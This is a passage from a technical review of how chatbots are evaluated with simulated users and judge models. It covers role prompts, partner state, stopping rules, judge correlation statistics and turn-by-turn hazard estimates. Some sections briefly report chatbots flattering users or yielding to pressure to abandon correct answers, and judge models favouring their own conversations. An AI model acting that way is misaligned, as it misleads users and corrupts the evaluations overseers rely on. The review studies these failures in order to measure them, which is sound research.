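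The other evidence for the approximation is a pair of flow diagrams that trace how the speaker's emotions lead to the listener's replies over six turns. The diagrams look alike, but to stay readable they leave out rare sequences of labels, with a cut-off of three occurrences for the human conversations and five for the model's. The higher cut-off suggests that the model's conversations repeated the same sequences more often.

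### Why the speaker became so grateful

The diagram of the model's conversations shows the speaker increasingly expressing gratitude as the conversation goes on, a pattern hardly visible in the human diagram. Svikhnushina and Pu think this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to favour the kind of answers that people rate highly. This training may have given the model an agreeable "personality" that it keeps when it plays someone in distress. They also attribute the change in the chatbots' replies to the speaker's different behaviour. This fits the table, because a speaker who says thank you gives a listener less to ask about and more reason to acknowledge the thanks or offer good wishes.

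They did not test this explanation, and the prompt may be partly responsible. It describes a speaker who expects empathy and understanding, so when the chatbot says it is sorry to hear the news, the speaker has received what they expected and would naturally say thank you. If the opening line has already told the story, the prompt also gives the speaker little else to say. An evaluator could separate these causes by deleting the clause about empathy, adding details that the opening line leaves out, or running the same prompt on a model without this training.

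### What a current role prompt contains

The loop has barely changed since 2023. The only new difficulty with chat models is that the model simulating the user is itself built to write as the assistant. The usual solution is to swap the slots, as in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that ought to ask their users questions. In the simulating model's prompt, the evaluated assistant's messages go in the user slot, and the simulated user's own messages go in the assistant slot. The swap doesn't appear in the evaluated assistant's prompt.

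The prompts have grown much longer. Many published examples tell the model to play a customer, because companies want to test customer-service chatbots, but parts of these prompts can be used for social roles too. The right-hand column below shows the landlord example rewritten in the current style.

| Part | In DEP | The same speaker in a fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | A speaker | A hospital porter of 52 who writes short messages and dislikes pity |
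| Goal | To receive empathy and understanding | To decide whether to tell their mother about the sale, without announcing this at the start |
| Knowledge | The landlord is selling | The landlord is selling, the speaker has lived there nine years, and nobody knows the buyer's plans |
| Rules for revealing facts | None | Mentions the mother only if the chatbot asks about home or family |
| Inner state | One emotion, set at the start | Starts anxious, relaxes if the chatbot listens, turns curt at unwanted advice |
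| Stopping rule | After three exchanges | When the speaker has decided, has lost patience or has sent ten messages |

### Profile and goal

In *SAGE*, Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025) build each prompt around a goal. They list everything a company's chatbot should be able to do and have a language model turn each item into a goal, such as comparing two delivery robots. They then pick a piece of company information relevant to the goal and generate a customer who might plausibly care about it. Using every goal on the list ensures that the test covers every function of the chatbot, which free conversation would not.

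The sample customer is a 32-year-old event coordinator from Karachi with a budget of $90,000 to $130,000, a set of personality traits, a marital status and a political leaning. Another prompt instructs a model to find contradictory pairs of attributes, such as a cleaning company with the name of an entertainment business. The remaining attributes can still conflict. The sample customer is "closed to experience" but also curious about innovative approaches, and the model playing this person has to choose which trait to show in the conversation.

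Shea and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to measure what each contributes. With the full prompt, conversations with a sales chatbot exposed 38.6 distinct faults on average over five runs. The average was 29.0 without the business attributes, such as budget and authority to buy, and 13.6 without the company information. The partner's knowledge therefore mattered more than these details of its profile. Human-likeness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 3, were 2.58 with the full prompt, 2.38 without the business attributes and 2.20 without the company information. Real people were rated 2.90.

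Real people's conversations exposed only 14.0 faults. A partner that finds more faults than people do is useful to a developer, but this does not show that it behaves like a person. The count also depends on a language model that sorts the faults, whose lists agreed only moderately with those of human experts (precision 0.73).

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from the same group, keeps this three-part scenario of profile, goal and knowledge. The goal remains hidden from the evaluated chatbot, as the emotion does in DEP. In customer service, the goal can also be used to grade the chatbot. *τ^τ-bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated customer a goal, such as cancelling a flight, and a program checks afterwards whether the database is in the right state. No database records whether a person felt understood, so a social test needs another way to judge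 whether the conversation achieved its purpose.

### What the partner knows and when to reveal it

Shi and colleagues publish the instructions for their simulated customer, which must treat any fact missing from its scenario as unknown and wait for the chatbot to ask before giving a particular piece of information. The simulated customer in *SAGE* is similarly prompted to claim not to remember an order number it was not given.

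This prevents invented facts like those in the landlord example, but makes the conversation somewhat less realistic. A customer can plausibly forget an order number, but a tenant who can't say how long they have lived in their home sounds odd. For social roles, a tester has to write down more of the person's life, or let the model invent harmless details and accept that they will differ between chatbots.

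A simulated partner that says too much can hide a chatbot's fault. Lu and colleagues describe a simulated customer who wants to return an item. When the shopping chatbot asks for the order number, one version of the customer gives only the number. The chatbot fails to find the order and gives up, when it should ask for something to verify the account. Another version clicks through the login and account pages to find the number, which fills its context with account details. It volunteers these along with the number, so the chatbot completes the return and the fault goes unnoticed.

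A model instructed to hold back facts still has those facts in its prompt. *Ask Now, Use Later* leaves them out of the prompt used to generate the opening message. The model receives only a general reason for getting in touch and a filtered hint about the task, so it cannot reveal the rest in that message.

Shi and colleagues use more detailed rules for another simulated role, a busy operations manager whom an AI developer must interview before building a customer-service system. The prompt sorts the facts by how the manager may discuss them. The manager shares facts that appear in no company document if the developer asks about the right topic, but must not add related facts. Where documents conflict, the manager says which version is current. On certain points that people often misread, the manager only confirms or rejects the developer's reading and does not supply the right one. The prompt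 contains no other facts, and each fact has an identifier, so the testers can tell exactly which ones the developer learned. The same design would suit a test of whether a chatbot draws out a reserved person.

Some of the facts a simulated person needs arise only during the conversation. For example, a support chatbot might advise a student to reschedule an exam, and a realistic student would try it and report what happened. Lu and colleagues simulate this with mock tools. When the simulated student "tries" to reschedule, a program randomly picks an outcome, such as a missing button or no available slots. This gives the student a definite event to report and adds variety to the tests.

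The full version of the partner in *VISTA* repeatedly reads the web page, decides whether to call a tool, and then clicks or types, until it ends the conversation or runs out of turns. Lu and colleagues compared this combined version with one that used only tools and one that used only the web page, using 100 conversations each. When GPT-5.4 played the customer, the combined version exposed 79 distinct failures in the shopping chatbot, against 64 and 69 for the others. It also received the highest ratings for human-likeness, but by small margins, such as 2.04 against 1.97 on a three-point scale. With 50 rated conversations per version, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

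### A state that changes during the conversation

The emotion in DEP's prompt stays the same throughout the conversation. The model can write a calmer line after a kind reply, but the procedure doesn't record whether the speaker has calmed down. Several current systems keep such a record and update it after every exchange.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with two prompts. The first gives a model the conversation and the user's current state and asks for an updated state. The second asks the model to write the user's next message from that state. In the paper's annotation scheme, the state covers the user's emotion, how overwhelmed or focused the user is, and what the user really wants. If a chatbot answered the anxious tenant with advice about mortgages, the first prompt might change the emotion to irritation, and the second would produce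 a curt reply. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) lets emotion and intent change with each turn, but allows beliefs and values to change only slowly and for a good reason. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) reduces the emotion to a number.

The state can also describe what a person understands. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates someone trying to learn about a topic from an assistant. It breaks the topic into concepts, records which ones depend on others, and marks the learner as *unaware* of each concept, *struggling* with it, having a *partial* understanding of it or knowing it well. The simulated learner may not bring up concepts marked *unaware* and makes mistakes with those marked *struggling*.

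After each reply from the assistant, a model labels how well the reply explained each concept, and fixed rules update the learner. A proper explanation raises a concept by one level. A passing mention can only move a concept from *unaware* to *struggling*. The learner cannot understand a concept better than the concepts it depends on, and learns more slowly when the assistant covers too much at once. Because rules make these changes, a tester can trace why a learner got stuck. The rules also simplify the learner, who, for example, never forgets anything within a session.

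A prompt for a simulated user must not fix an outcome that the chatbot is supposed to influence. Tennenholtz and colleagues contrast a user with little patience, a trait the person brings to the conversation, with a user who "ends up frustrated", an outcome. If the prompt specifies the outcome, the simulated user may become frustrated however well the chatbot behaves.

They give the example of a shop where 80% of customers buy when an agent recommends one product and 20% buy when it recommends another. An old agent recommended each product half the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. If a simulator learns from those conversations and treats "ends in a purchase" as a fixed property of half its customers, a new agent that always recommends the first product will still sell to only half of the simulated customers, although it would sell to 80% of real ones. DEP avoids this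 mistake because the emotion, the situation and the expectation exist before the chatbot's first reply.

### When to stop

DEP's fixed length keeps the comparison with the iEval conversations simple. Current prompts usually let the partner end the conversation by writing a special marker that the program recognises, with a maximum length as a fallback. The wording of this rule can decide whether a chatbot passes. Shi and colleagues warn their simulated customer that agreeing to a refund is different from receiving confirmation of it. If the customer leaves right after agreeing, the chatbot has no turn in which to carry out the request.

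That customer normally stays until the task is complete, but real people sometimes give up. In *Mind2Dialogue*, the simulated user may leave abruptly when frustration peaks. Lee and colleagues end a session when the learner has mastered the topic, when several signs of stalled progress persist over five exchanges, or after 15 exchanges at most. A social test needs to let the simulated person leave early, because driving away an upset person is one of the worst things a chatbot can do, and the test can't detect that failure if the person always stays.

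Letting the model decide when to stop does not guarantee a conversation of natural length. Tennenholtz and colleagues compared prompted models with users in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Real users averaged 4.31 exchanges. A model prompted with a profile of the user averaged 6.45, and one prompted with a summary of the whole scenario averaged 8.62. An explicit limit brought the second figure down to 4.45, but the model still wrote highly detailed requests 38.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people. It packed its requirements into its messages, whereas real users would have refined their request as they went along. A simulator they trained to write down its state before each message averaged 4.78 without a limit, but this result does not show that a prompt alone could do the same.

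### Following the prompt too closely

An evaluator can check whether the partner keeps to its prompt. Lu and colleagues have a judge model compare the messages of the partner, a simulated customer, with the goal, profile and knowledge it received. Between 92% and 100% passed each check, whichever model played the customer. Yet when GPT-5.4 played the part, human annotators rated the messages only between 1.92 and 2.26 out of 3 for human-likeness. The checks detect a customer who forgets their goal or invents an order, but they don't measure whether the customer sounds human.

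A very high score for staying in character may even be a warning sign. Tennenholtz and colleagues had a model read real conversations and write a profile of each user, then prompted another model to play that user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompted model's messages scored 0.90 for matching the profile, while the real users' messages, on which the profiles were based, scored only 0.72. A judge model from a different company found an even wider gap. A tester who keeps revising a role prompt until the model never breaks character may therefore create a partner who is more consistent than any real user.

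## Turning the conversations into scores

DEP's conversation step produces 1,920 transcripts but no ratings. Svikhnushina and Pu use text-davinci-003 to produce the ratings, so the model that played the speaker also judges the listener.

### From a word to a number

The scoring prompt repeats the speaker's emotion and situation and presents the conversation as having already happened. It then gives the six messages and ends with "I would rate the Listener in my dialog as", a blank, and iEval's three options: Bad, Okay and Good.

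Many commercial models return only text, so a program cannot see how close the model came to choosing another word. DEP takes the word as it stands and converts it with a fixed table, which Svikhnushina and Pu call a verbalizer. If y(d) is the word the model writes after reading conversation d, and v converts words to numbers, a system with N conversations scores

S = [v(y(d₁)) + v(y(d₂)) + … + v(y(d_N))] / N

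If Bad, Okay and Good count as 1, 2 and 3, a system with 40 Bad conversations, 80 Okay and 120 Good averages 560/240, or 2.33. Any other evenly spaced numbers would give the same Pearson correlation with human ratings, because the coefficient doesn't depend on a scale's unit or starting point. Uneven spacing, such as 1, 2 and 5, could change the correlation.

A "system" here is one chatbot in one emotional setting, because the iEval workers had rated some chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations. Four chatbots in two settings make eight systems, each with 240 conversations.

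### Examples and instructions

Svikhnushina and Pu tried the scoring prompt with and without two additions. The first is a set of three finished conversations, rated Bad, Okay and Good. In the Bad example for unhappy situations, the speaker has narrowly failed a maths test and the listener says it is thinking of going back to school. The Okay listener asks "Oh no, what happened?" twice about the same turbulent flight. The Good listener hears about dead fish on a lake shore, asks if the speaker is all right and says it sounds scary. Most current models would easily match the Good listener, so a tester who reused these examples today would probably get Good almost every time.

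The second addition is a short instruction on what separates good listeners from bad ones. In unhappy situations, good listeners clarify what happened, sympathise and suggest solutions, while bad ones ignore the emotion, repeat themselves or talk about themselves. In happy situations, good listeners ask follow-up questions and give their own view of the news.

| Scoring prompt | Correlation with human ratings, eight systems | 95% interval |
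|---|---|---|
| No examples, no instructions | 0.748 | 0.09 to 0.95 |
| Instructions only | 0.651 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| Examples only | 0.892 | 0.50 to 0.98 |
| Examples and instructions | 0.954 | 0.76 to 0.99 |

Without examples, the model gave scores that were too high, and Svikhnushina and Pu credit the examples with removing this bias. Raising every system's scores equally would not have lowered the correlation, so the bias must have varied between systems. It may have raised the scores of poor chatbots more than those of good ones. The instructions made the scores less scattered, but they helped only when combined with examples. This is plausible because a description of good listening does not specify how bad a reply must be to count as Bad.

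### How much eight systems can show

The intervals in the table come from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity z with a roughly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.954, z is 1.87. With eight systems the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the 95% interval for z runs from about 1.00 to 2.75. Converting these limits back gives correlations of 0.76 and 0.99. The same calculation for the plain prompt's 0.748 gives limits of 0.09 and 0.95.

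Even 0.76 would be a strong correlation, so the best prompt's scores clearly track the human scores to some extent. The ranking of the four prompts is much less certain. Their overlapping intervals do not prove them equal, because all four are compared with the same human scores. But with only eight data points, one or two systems can account for the difference between 0.892 and 0.954. Svikhnushina and Pu also chose the best of the four prompts using the same data they report, which tends to inflate that prompt's correlation.

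The calculation assumes eight independent systems, but there are only four chatbots, each counted in two settings. Blender, for example, counts once for happy situations and once for unhappy ones. If each chatbot's two settings always rose and fell together, there would effectively be four points, and the interval for 0.954 would run from −0.09 to above 0.99. The actual uncertainty lies between these two cases. Human ratings add more uncertainty. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that automatic scores and human averages may agree by chance in one round of data collection and not in the next.

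The prompt was also tested on the same study it was built from. Svikhnushina and Pu picked the example conversations from iEval, based the instructions on its findings about what makes people rate a listener well, and then compared the results with iEval's ratings. Six examples out of 1,920 conversations cannot give away the answers, but the prompt did include information about what these workers valued and how these chatbots write. The 0.954 shows that DEP can reproduce a study whose results helped to shape it. A harder test would use the same prompt with new chatbots and new raters.

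The human and automatic scores also come from different conversations, because the workers rated their own chats and the model rated the chats it had generated. The figure therefore cannot show whether the model would give a conversation the same rating as the person in it did.

### Scoring conversations from other studies

Svikhnushina and Pu also tested the scoring on two existing collections of conversations, using new examples, a new instruction about open-ended talk and a five-point scale. FED contains 124 conversations, some between two people and others between a person and one of two chatbots. DEP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.655 with the human ratings of these conversations, compared with 0.547 for the best earlier method. Part of this correlation may come from distinguishing people from chatbots. On DSTC9, which covers 11 chatbots, DEP's correlation was 0.274 at the dialogue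 level, compared with an earlier best of 0.147, and 0.980 at the system level, compared with 0.907.

With 11 chatbots, the interval for 0.980 is 0.92 to 0.99, so this result is more reliable than the one from iEval. But text-davinci-003 took no part in these conversations, so the two tests check only the scoring. A judge model that scores transcripts of real people well may still be inaccurate when another model generates the speaker.

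Both collections also contain third-party ratings, while DEP is meant to stand in for first-party ones. The choice of raters can matter a lot. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with the ratings of two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers' averages were reliable, so they were not answering at random, but they seem to have valued different qualities in the summaries.

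### People who chat and people who read

iEval has first-party ratings, so they can be compared directly with third-party ratings. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) asked three people who had not taken part to rate each conversation. They rejected and replaced about a quarter of the submissions, mostly because the raters had rushed or contradicted themselves. They also had GPT-4 rate the conversations using DEP's instructions.

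The readers hardly agreed with each other. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. For DSTC9's raters it was about 0, which helps explain why DEP's dialogue-level correlation there is so low, because no method can closely predict ratings that are mostly noise.

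| Agreement with the participants' own ratings | Human readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, by conversation | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Pearson, by system | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Spearman, by system | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that reading a conversation is a poor substitute for having it. Some of the gap may be because the readers rushed. They spent 7.6 minutes on a task that took the original workers, who also had to chat, 20.6 minutes. Each task had eight conversations, so the readers spent less than a minute on average reading each one and rating it on six questions.

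A rough calculation shows how much this noise matters. If 0.11 is the reliability of one reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three readers a reliability of 3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11), or 0.27. The correlation between that average and any other measure should then be no higher than about √0.27, or 0.52. If the 0.32 in the table refers to such averages, a panel large enough to cancel the noise might reach about 0.6, which is GPT-4's level. In that case, the correlation would be low more because individual readers are inconsistent than because a transcript leaves things out.

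GPT-4 had another advantage over the readers, because its instructions summarised what the original participants had valued. Its lead is useful to anyone who needs an inexpensive judge, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 understands how people feel better than the readers do.

Judge models have outperformed individual readers elsewhere too. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators decided which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, and they agreed with each other in 47.4% of cases. Two judge models agreed with the annotators 59.0% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 83.2% when both judges chose the same system and the annotator did not call a tie. The annotators called ties in 22% of their ratings, but the judges almost never did, so a judge's preference may reflect a difference that people barely notice.

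Judge models match participants' own ratings less well when the conversations are more alike. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested four judge models on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had each reported afterwards how well theirs went. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with those reports. When a very successful conversation was paired with a very unsuccessful one, this judge scored the successful one higher 93.6% of the time, but choosing the longer transcript was right 83.2% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, every judge was right less than 70% of the time. The judges were small models and the conversations were between humans, so the figures do not carry over directly to current chatbots. They do suggest that GPT-4's 0.59 on iEval is partly due to the inclusion of MIME, whose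 incoherence is easy to spot.

A reader knows least about what the person wanted. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with language models on topics such as money and friendship. After each reply, the participants answered yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and what they would have preferred it to do. Eleven other models then tried to predict the answers. All of them predicted the answers about what the model had done more accurately (at least 0.83) than the answers about preferences (0.77 to 0.83). On a small sample, three human readers predicted preferences about as well as the models did. The models were also noticeably worse at following the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis, which is a serious weakness in a judge of chatbots that people use for support.

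### Why the readers still reached 0.97

The readers' ratings had a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.97, slightly higher than DEP's 0.954, but they did not reproduce most of iEval's findings. In iEval, the participants' ratings differed between chatbots and between happy and unhappy situations, and the differences between chatbots depended on the situation. From the readers' ratings, Svikhnushina and Pu could establish only that one chatbot differed from the rest.

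Averaging hundreds of ratings per system hides the readers' individual errors, and Pearson correlation depends mainly on how well they place the best and worst chatbots. They had to get little else right, as their rank correlation of 0.61 shows. With only eight systems, a rank correlation of that size could be chance (p = 0.11).

A high system-level Pearson correlation is therefore only weak evidence that a judge model is good. A low correlation would be a bad sign, but people who barely agreed with each other and missed the effect of mood still achieved a high one. Outliers also raised the correlations in the translation data of Mathur and colleagues. In samples of ten systems, every automatic measure correlated above 0.97 with human scores whenever the sample included the most extreme outlier.

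Recent chatbot evaluations have the same weakness. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared human and automatic ratings of nine assistants that helped people write documents. Seven assistants had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82 out of ten, and the other two, both small Phi-3 models, had 7.45 and 5.92. Across all the versions of the simulated user, the system-level Pearson correlation between the human and automatic ratings was 0.86 to 0.96, but the rank correlation was only 0.17 to 0.47. A label that records only whether an assistant is a Phi-3 model has a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the published human averages.

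The rank correlations may be low only because the seven good assistants are too similar to rank. But the high Pearson correlations don't show that the judge can tell these assistants apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that when evaluating search engines, adding more varied systems raises the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones.

Mathur and colleagues' remedy is to check, for each pair of systems, whether the automatic method picks the one people prefer. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants that converse with a simulated user, applies this only to pairs whose human ratings differ significantly, so near-ties do not count against the judge. Its coherence judge agreed only moderately with people on single dialogues (a weighted kappa of 0.51, where kappa, like alpha, is agreement corrected for chance) but ordered 84.3% of the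 pairs correctly, which a developer can read as about one wrong choice in six.

Comparing pairs of systems also shows how much a ranking depends on the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judge models ranked the same nine systems. Of the 36 possible pairs, two judges reversed two each compared with the ranking from human votes, two reversed six each, and one reversed fifteen. A majority vote of all five did no better than the best single judges, and two cheaper models matched people more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic. DEP's results come from one judge, so we don't know how another would have ranked the same chatbots.

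### The partner as judge

In DEP, the simulated partner also acts as the judge, to imitate first-party rating. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, give a reason why taking part should matter: people often keep their opinion of a reply to themselves. A user who notices that an answer is incomplete may simply rephrase the question, and an outside judge then mistakes this sign of dissatisfaction for a new question.

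This argument is weaker for text-davinci-003 than for a person. A person remembers being bored or annoyed, but the model starts each scoring request with only the text in its prompt. Another model given the same role prompt and transcript would have the same evidence. The partner would have more evidence only if it recorded private reactions during the conversation.

Naous and colleagues built partners that do this. Before each message, the simulated user writes private notes with a thought about the last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether its reaction is praise, criticism or neither. They trained these partners on real users' conversations with ChatGPT, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes in the training data by guessing what the users had been thinking. They tested the ratings on conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected from real people, who had rated their assistants.

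| Size of the model | Prompted to play the user | Trained with private notes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The figures are rank correlations with the real users' ratings. Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the gain for the largest could be due to chance. In this test, the simulated users read other people's conversations, so it measures how well they predict a participant's opinion. It does not show that a partner judges its own conversations better than an outsider would.

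When the same model plays the partner and judges the conversation, its mistakes can reinforce each other. In DEP, the model may thank the listener often as the speaker, then treat those thanks as proof that the listener did well when it acts as the judge. Using a different judge solves only part of this problem, because the new judge still reads the same thanks in the transcript.

Judge models also tend to favour text from their own model, a habit known as self-preference. It is hard to measure, because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may simply be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing each judge's scores with a separate estimate of an answer's quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, keep the answer fixed and compare judges:

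self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If seven other models give a conversation an average rank of 4.6 and the model that produced it ranks it 4th, that model has ranked its own conversation 0.6 positions higher than the others did.

Ansari and colleagues had eight models play a doctor in 200 conversations with a simulated patient, then had the same eight rank the conversations without knowing which model had played the doctor. On average, a judge ranked its own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 positions higher than the other judges did, with no clear change between two and eight turns. For single answers to medical questions, the bias was 1.22 positions, and it appeared whether or not the judges had a list of criteria. Telling the judges who had written each answer weakened the bias slightly, so hiding names does not remove it. The other judges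 include a second model from the same company, so these figures understate the bias if related models favour each other.

In 2023 this bias could hardly affect DEP's ranking, because text-davinci-003 was not one of the chatbots being tested. Today the obvious choices for partner and judge are often among the chatbots a tester wants to compare. Dou and colleagues looked for self-preference in five judge models and found none. In maths tutoring, for example, GPT-4o gave its own tutoring the highest scores, but three of the other judges also scored GPT-4o's tutoring highest. However, they compared average scores for each assistant, which is a less sensitive test than comparing ranks for the same conversation. They then used versions of GPT-4o as the simulated user, the judge and one of the assistants.

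*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, takes the simple precaution of barring the tested models from judging. Its judges agreed closely with people (kappa up to 0.87), but they were checking replies against written lists of specific requirements. A tester can use similar lists for some social behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked about the person's situation. Agreement is less consistent for broader ratings. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which covers emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, a GPT-4o judge tracked human ratings well for tone and empathy, but less well for fine ethical distinctions, on which the human raters also agreed less with each other.

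None of these experiments isolates the effect of making the partner the judge. Ansari and colleagues, for instance, kept the model that played the patient out of the judging. A direct test would have two models each play the speaker with the same chatbots and then score all the conversations. If each model gave higher scores to the conversations in which it had played the speaker, the dual role would be distorting the results. To find out whether taking part gives the partner any insight, the tester would also need people to rate their own conversations, and then check whether the partner's scores or the other model's came closer to theirs.

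## How many turns a behaviour needs to appear

A tester who has written a role prompt must also decide how long the conversation should run. The *target behaviour*, the conduct the tester wants to observe, such as empathy or flattery, may appear in the chatbot's first reply or only after long persuasion. Svikhnushina and Pu write that a more specific prompt lets a chatbot show its behaviour sooner, while a generic opening needs more turns.

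Svikhnushina and Pu assert this without testing it. They stopped all DEP conversations after six turns, or three exchanges, and tried no other length. Three exchanges may be too few even with DEP's specific prompts, because the chatbots' questions were still becoming rarer at the third reply.

Details about the speaker's situation can plausibly make a behaviour appear in fewer turns. A tenant whose prompt mentions the sale of the building can raise it at once, so the chatbot can show empathy in its first reply. Other details can delay the behaviour. If the prompt tells the tenant to mention their mother only when asked about family, the chatbot may need several exchanges to find out about her.

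### Counting exchanges until the behaviour appears

To find out when a behaviour appears, the judge model has to score every reply separately, because DEP gives only one rating for the whole conversation. The tester notes the first exchange that shows the behaviour and estimates what statisticians call the *hazard*, h(t), which is the chance that the behaviour first appears in exchange t if it has not appeared before. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the hazard to conversations of up to eight exchanges in which a user tries to talk a model out of a correct answer.

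The share of conversations that have shown the behaviour by exchange T is

F(T) = 1 − [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(T)]

If h is the same in every exchange, this becomes F(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T. Solving for T gives the length needed to catch a share p of cases:

T = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − h), rounded up

| Chance per exchange (h) | Share caught in three exchanges | Exchanges needed to catch 90% |
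|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 11 |
| 0.4 | 78% | 5 |

In these terms, Svikhnushina and Pu claim that a specific prompt raises h in the early exchanges. A tester could check this by running the same chatbots with a specific and a generic prompt and fitting a model of the kind in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026):

ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + βx

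x is 1 for the specific prompt and 0 for the generic one, and α(t) lets the chance of the behaviour appearing differ from one exchange to the next. If β is clearly above zero, the specific prompt makes the behaviour appear sooner.

### Conversations that end before the behaviour appears

Some conversations stop before the chatbot has shown the behaviour, and nobody knows whether it would have done so later. Statisticians call such cases *right-censored*. Suppose a tester starts 100 conversations, and in 10 of them the chatbot flatters the user in the first exchange. In another 40, the simulated partner leaves after that exchange. The other 50 continue, and in 10 of those, flattery first appears in the second exchange.

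Dividing the 20 cases by all 100 conversations gives 20%, which is right only if the 40 short conversations would have stayed free of flattery. Leaving those 40 out gives 20/60, or 33%, but this discards the information that they got through one exchange without flattery. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical research, uses each conversation for as long as it lasts. It estimates h(1) as 10/100 and h(2) as 10/50, so F(2) is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

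This estimate is fair only if the conversations that stopped were as likely to show the behaviour as those that went on. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used a stopping rule that probably breaks this assumption. Its simulated users tried to form an attachment to a chatbot over at most 12 exchanges. They could stop early if the chatbot had resisted so firmly that more pressure would seem implausible, or had accepted so fully that there was nothing left to escalate. Most of the 800 conversations ended before the limit. Those that ended in a firm refusal probably involved more resistant chatbots, so the Kaplan–Meier method would overestimate how many of them would eventually have given in.

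Huang and colleagues made the opposite selection, keeping only those real conversations, two to five exchanges long, that began without a violation and later contained one. A tester cannot estimate h from these conversations because they exclude every conversation without a violation.

### Why the chance changes as the conversation goes on

If h, the chance of a fault in each reply, stayed constant throughout a conversation, there would be little reason to hold long conversations. A hundred conversations of four exchanges produce 400 replies, the same number as 20 conversations of 20 exchanges, and would be expected to reveal as many faults. Long conversations are worth having when h grows as the conversation continues, and several things can make it grow or shrink.

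The number of turns a behaviour needs to appear depends partly on the simulated user's plan. In the attachment condition of the study by Singh and colleagues, the simulated user first expresses appreciation that goes beyond the chatbot's usefulness, later speaks of a genuine connection, and finally treats the chatbot as central to their life. A chatbot that accepts thanks but refuses declarations of love is unlikely to show that refusal in the early turns, so testing for it requires the later ones.

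One bad reply from a chatbot also makes others somewhat more likely. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model play users with conditions such as depression or mania. They took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower for concerning behaviour than when the conversation continued from the original reply.

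The topic can also affect how many turns a test needs. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far a model's internal activity moves away from its usual assistant character during conversations with a simulated user. In 100 conversations per topic, Qwen 3 32B drifted only slightly when it helped with coding or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A test of emotional support may therefore need more turns than a coding test.

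Finally, h can fall because the conversations differ from each other. Suppose half of them have a constant h of 0.4 and half a constant h of 0.05. In the first exchange, the average h is 0.225. By the sixth, the behaviour has already appeared in most of the conversations with the higher h, and the average h among conversations where it has not yet appeared is about 0.08. A tester who extrapolated from the first exchange would expect the behaviour to appear in 90% of conversations within 10 exchanges, but it would take 32.

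### Spot the Bot

In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) used survival analysis, which models the time until an event, to measure how long chatbots could pass for human in conversations with each other. They assumed that every chatbot would eventually be recognised as a bot. Each pair of chatbots held 45 conversations. Crowd workers read the beginnings of these, mixed with conversations between people, and labelled each speaker as human, bot or unsure.

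Some workers saw two exchanges of a conversation, while others saw three or five. For chatbots trained on EmpatheticDialogues, the lengths were one, two and three exchanges because the conversations in that dataset are short. If a reader chose "bot" after three exchanges, the reader had detected the chatbot somewhere in those three, but the label does not show where. If the reader chose "human" or "unsure", the chatbot had survived, or gone undetected, for at least three exchanges. Deriu and colleagues combined both kinds of label into a survival curve for each chatbot. They had first asked readers to mark the point at which they became sure, but the answers were too erratic.

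The survival curves ranked the chatbots in the same order as a simple count of head-to-head wins, except that two chatbots neither method could reliably separate swapped places. The curves are therefore more useful for showing how a chatbot fares in conversations of different lengths than for ranking. Deriu and colleagues also related survival to readers' opinions of each chatbot, and found that making sense often mattered, while giving specific answers mostly did not.

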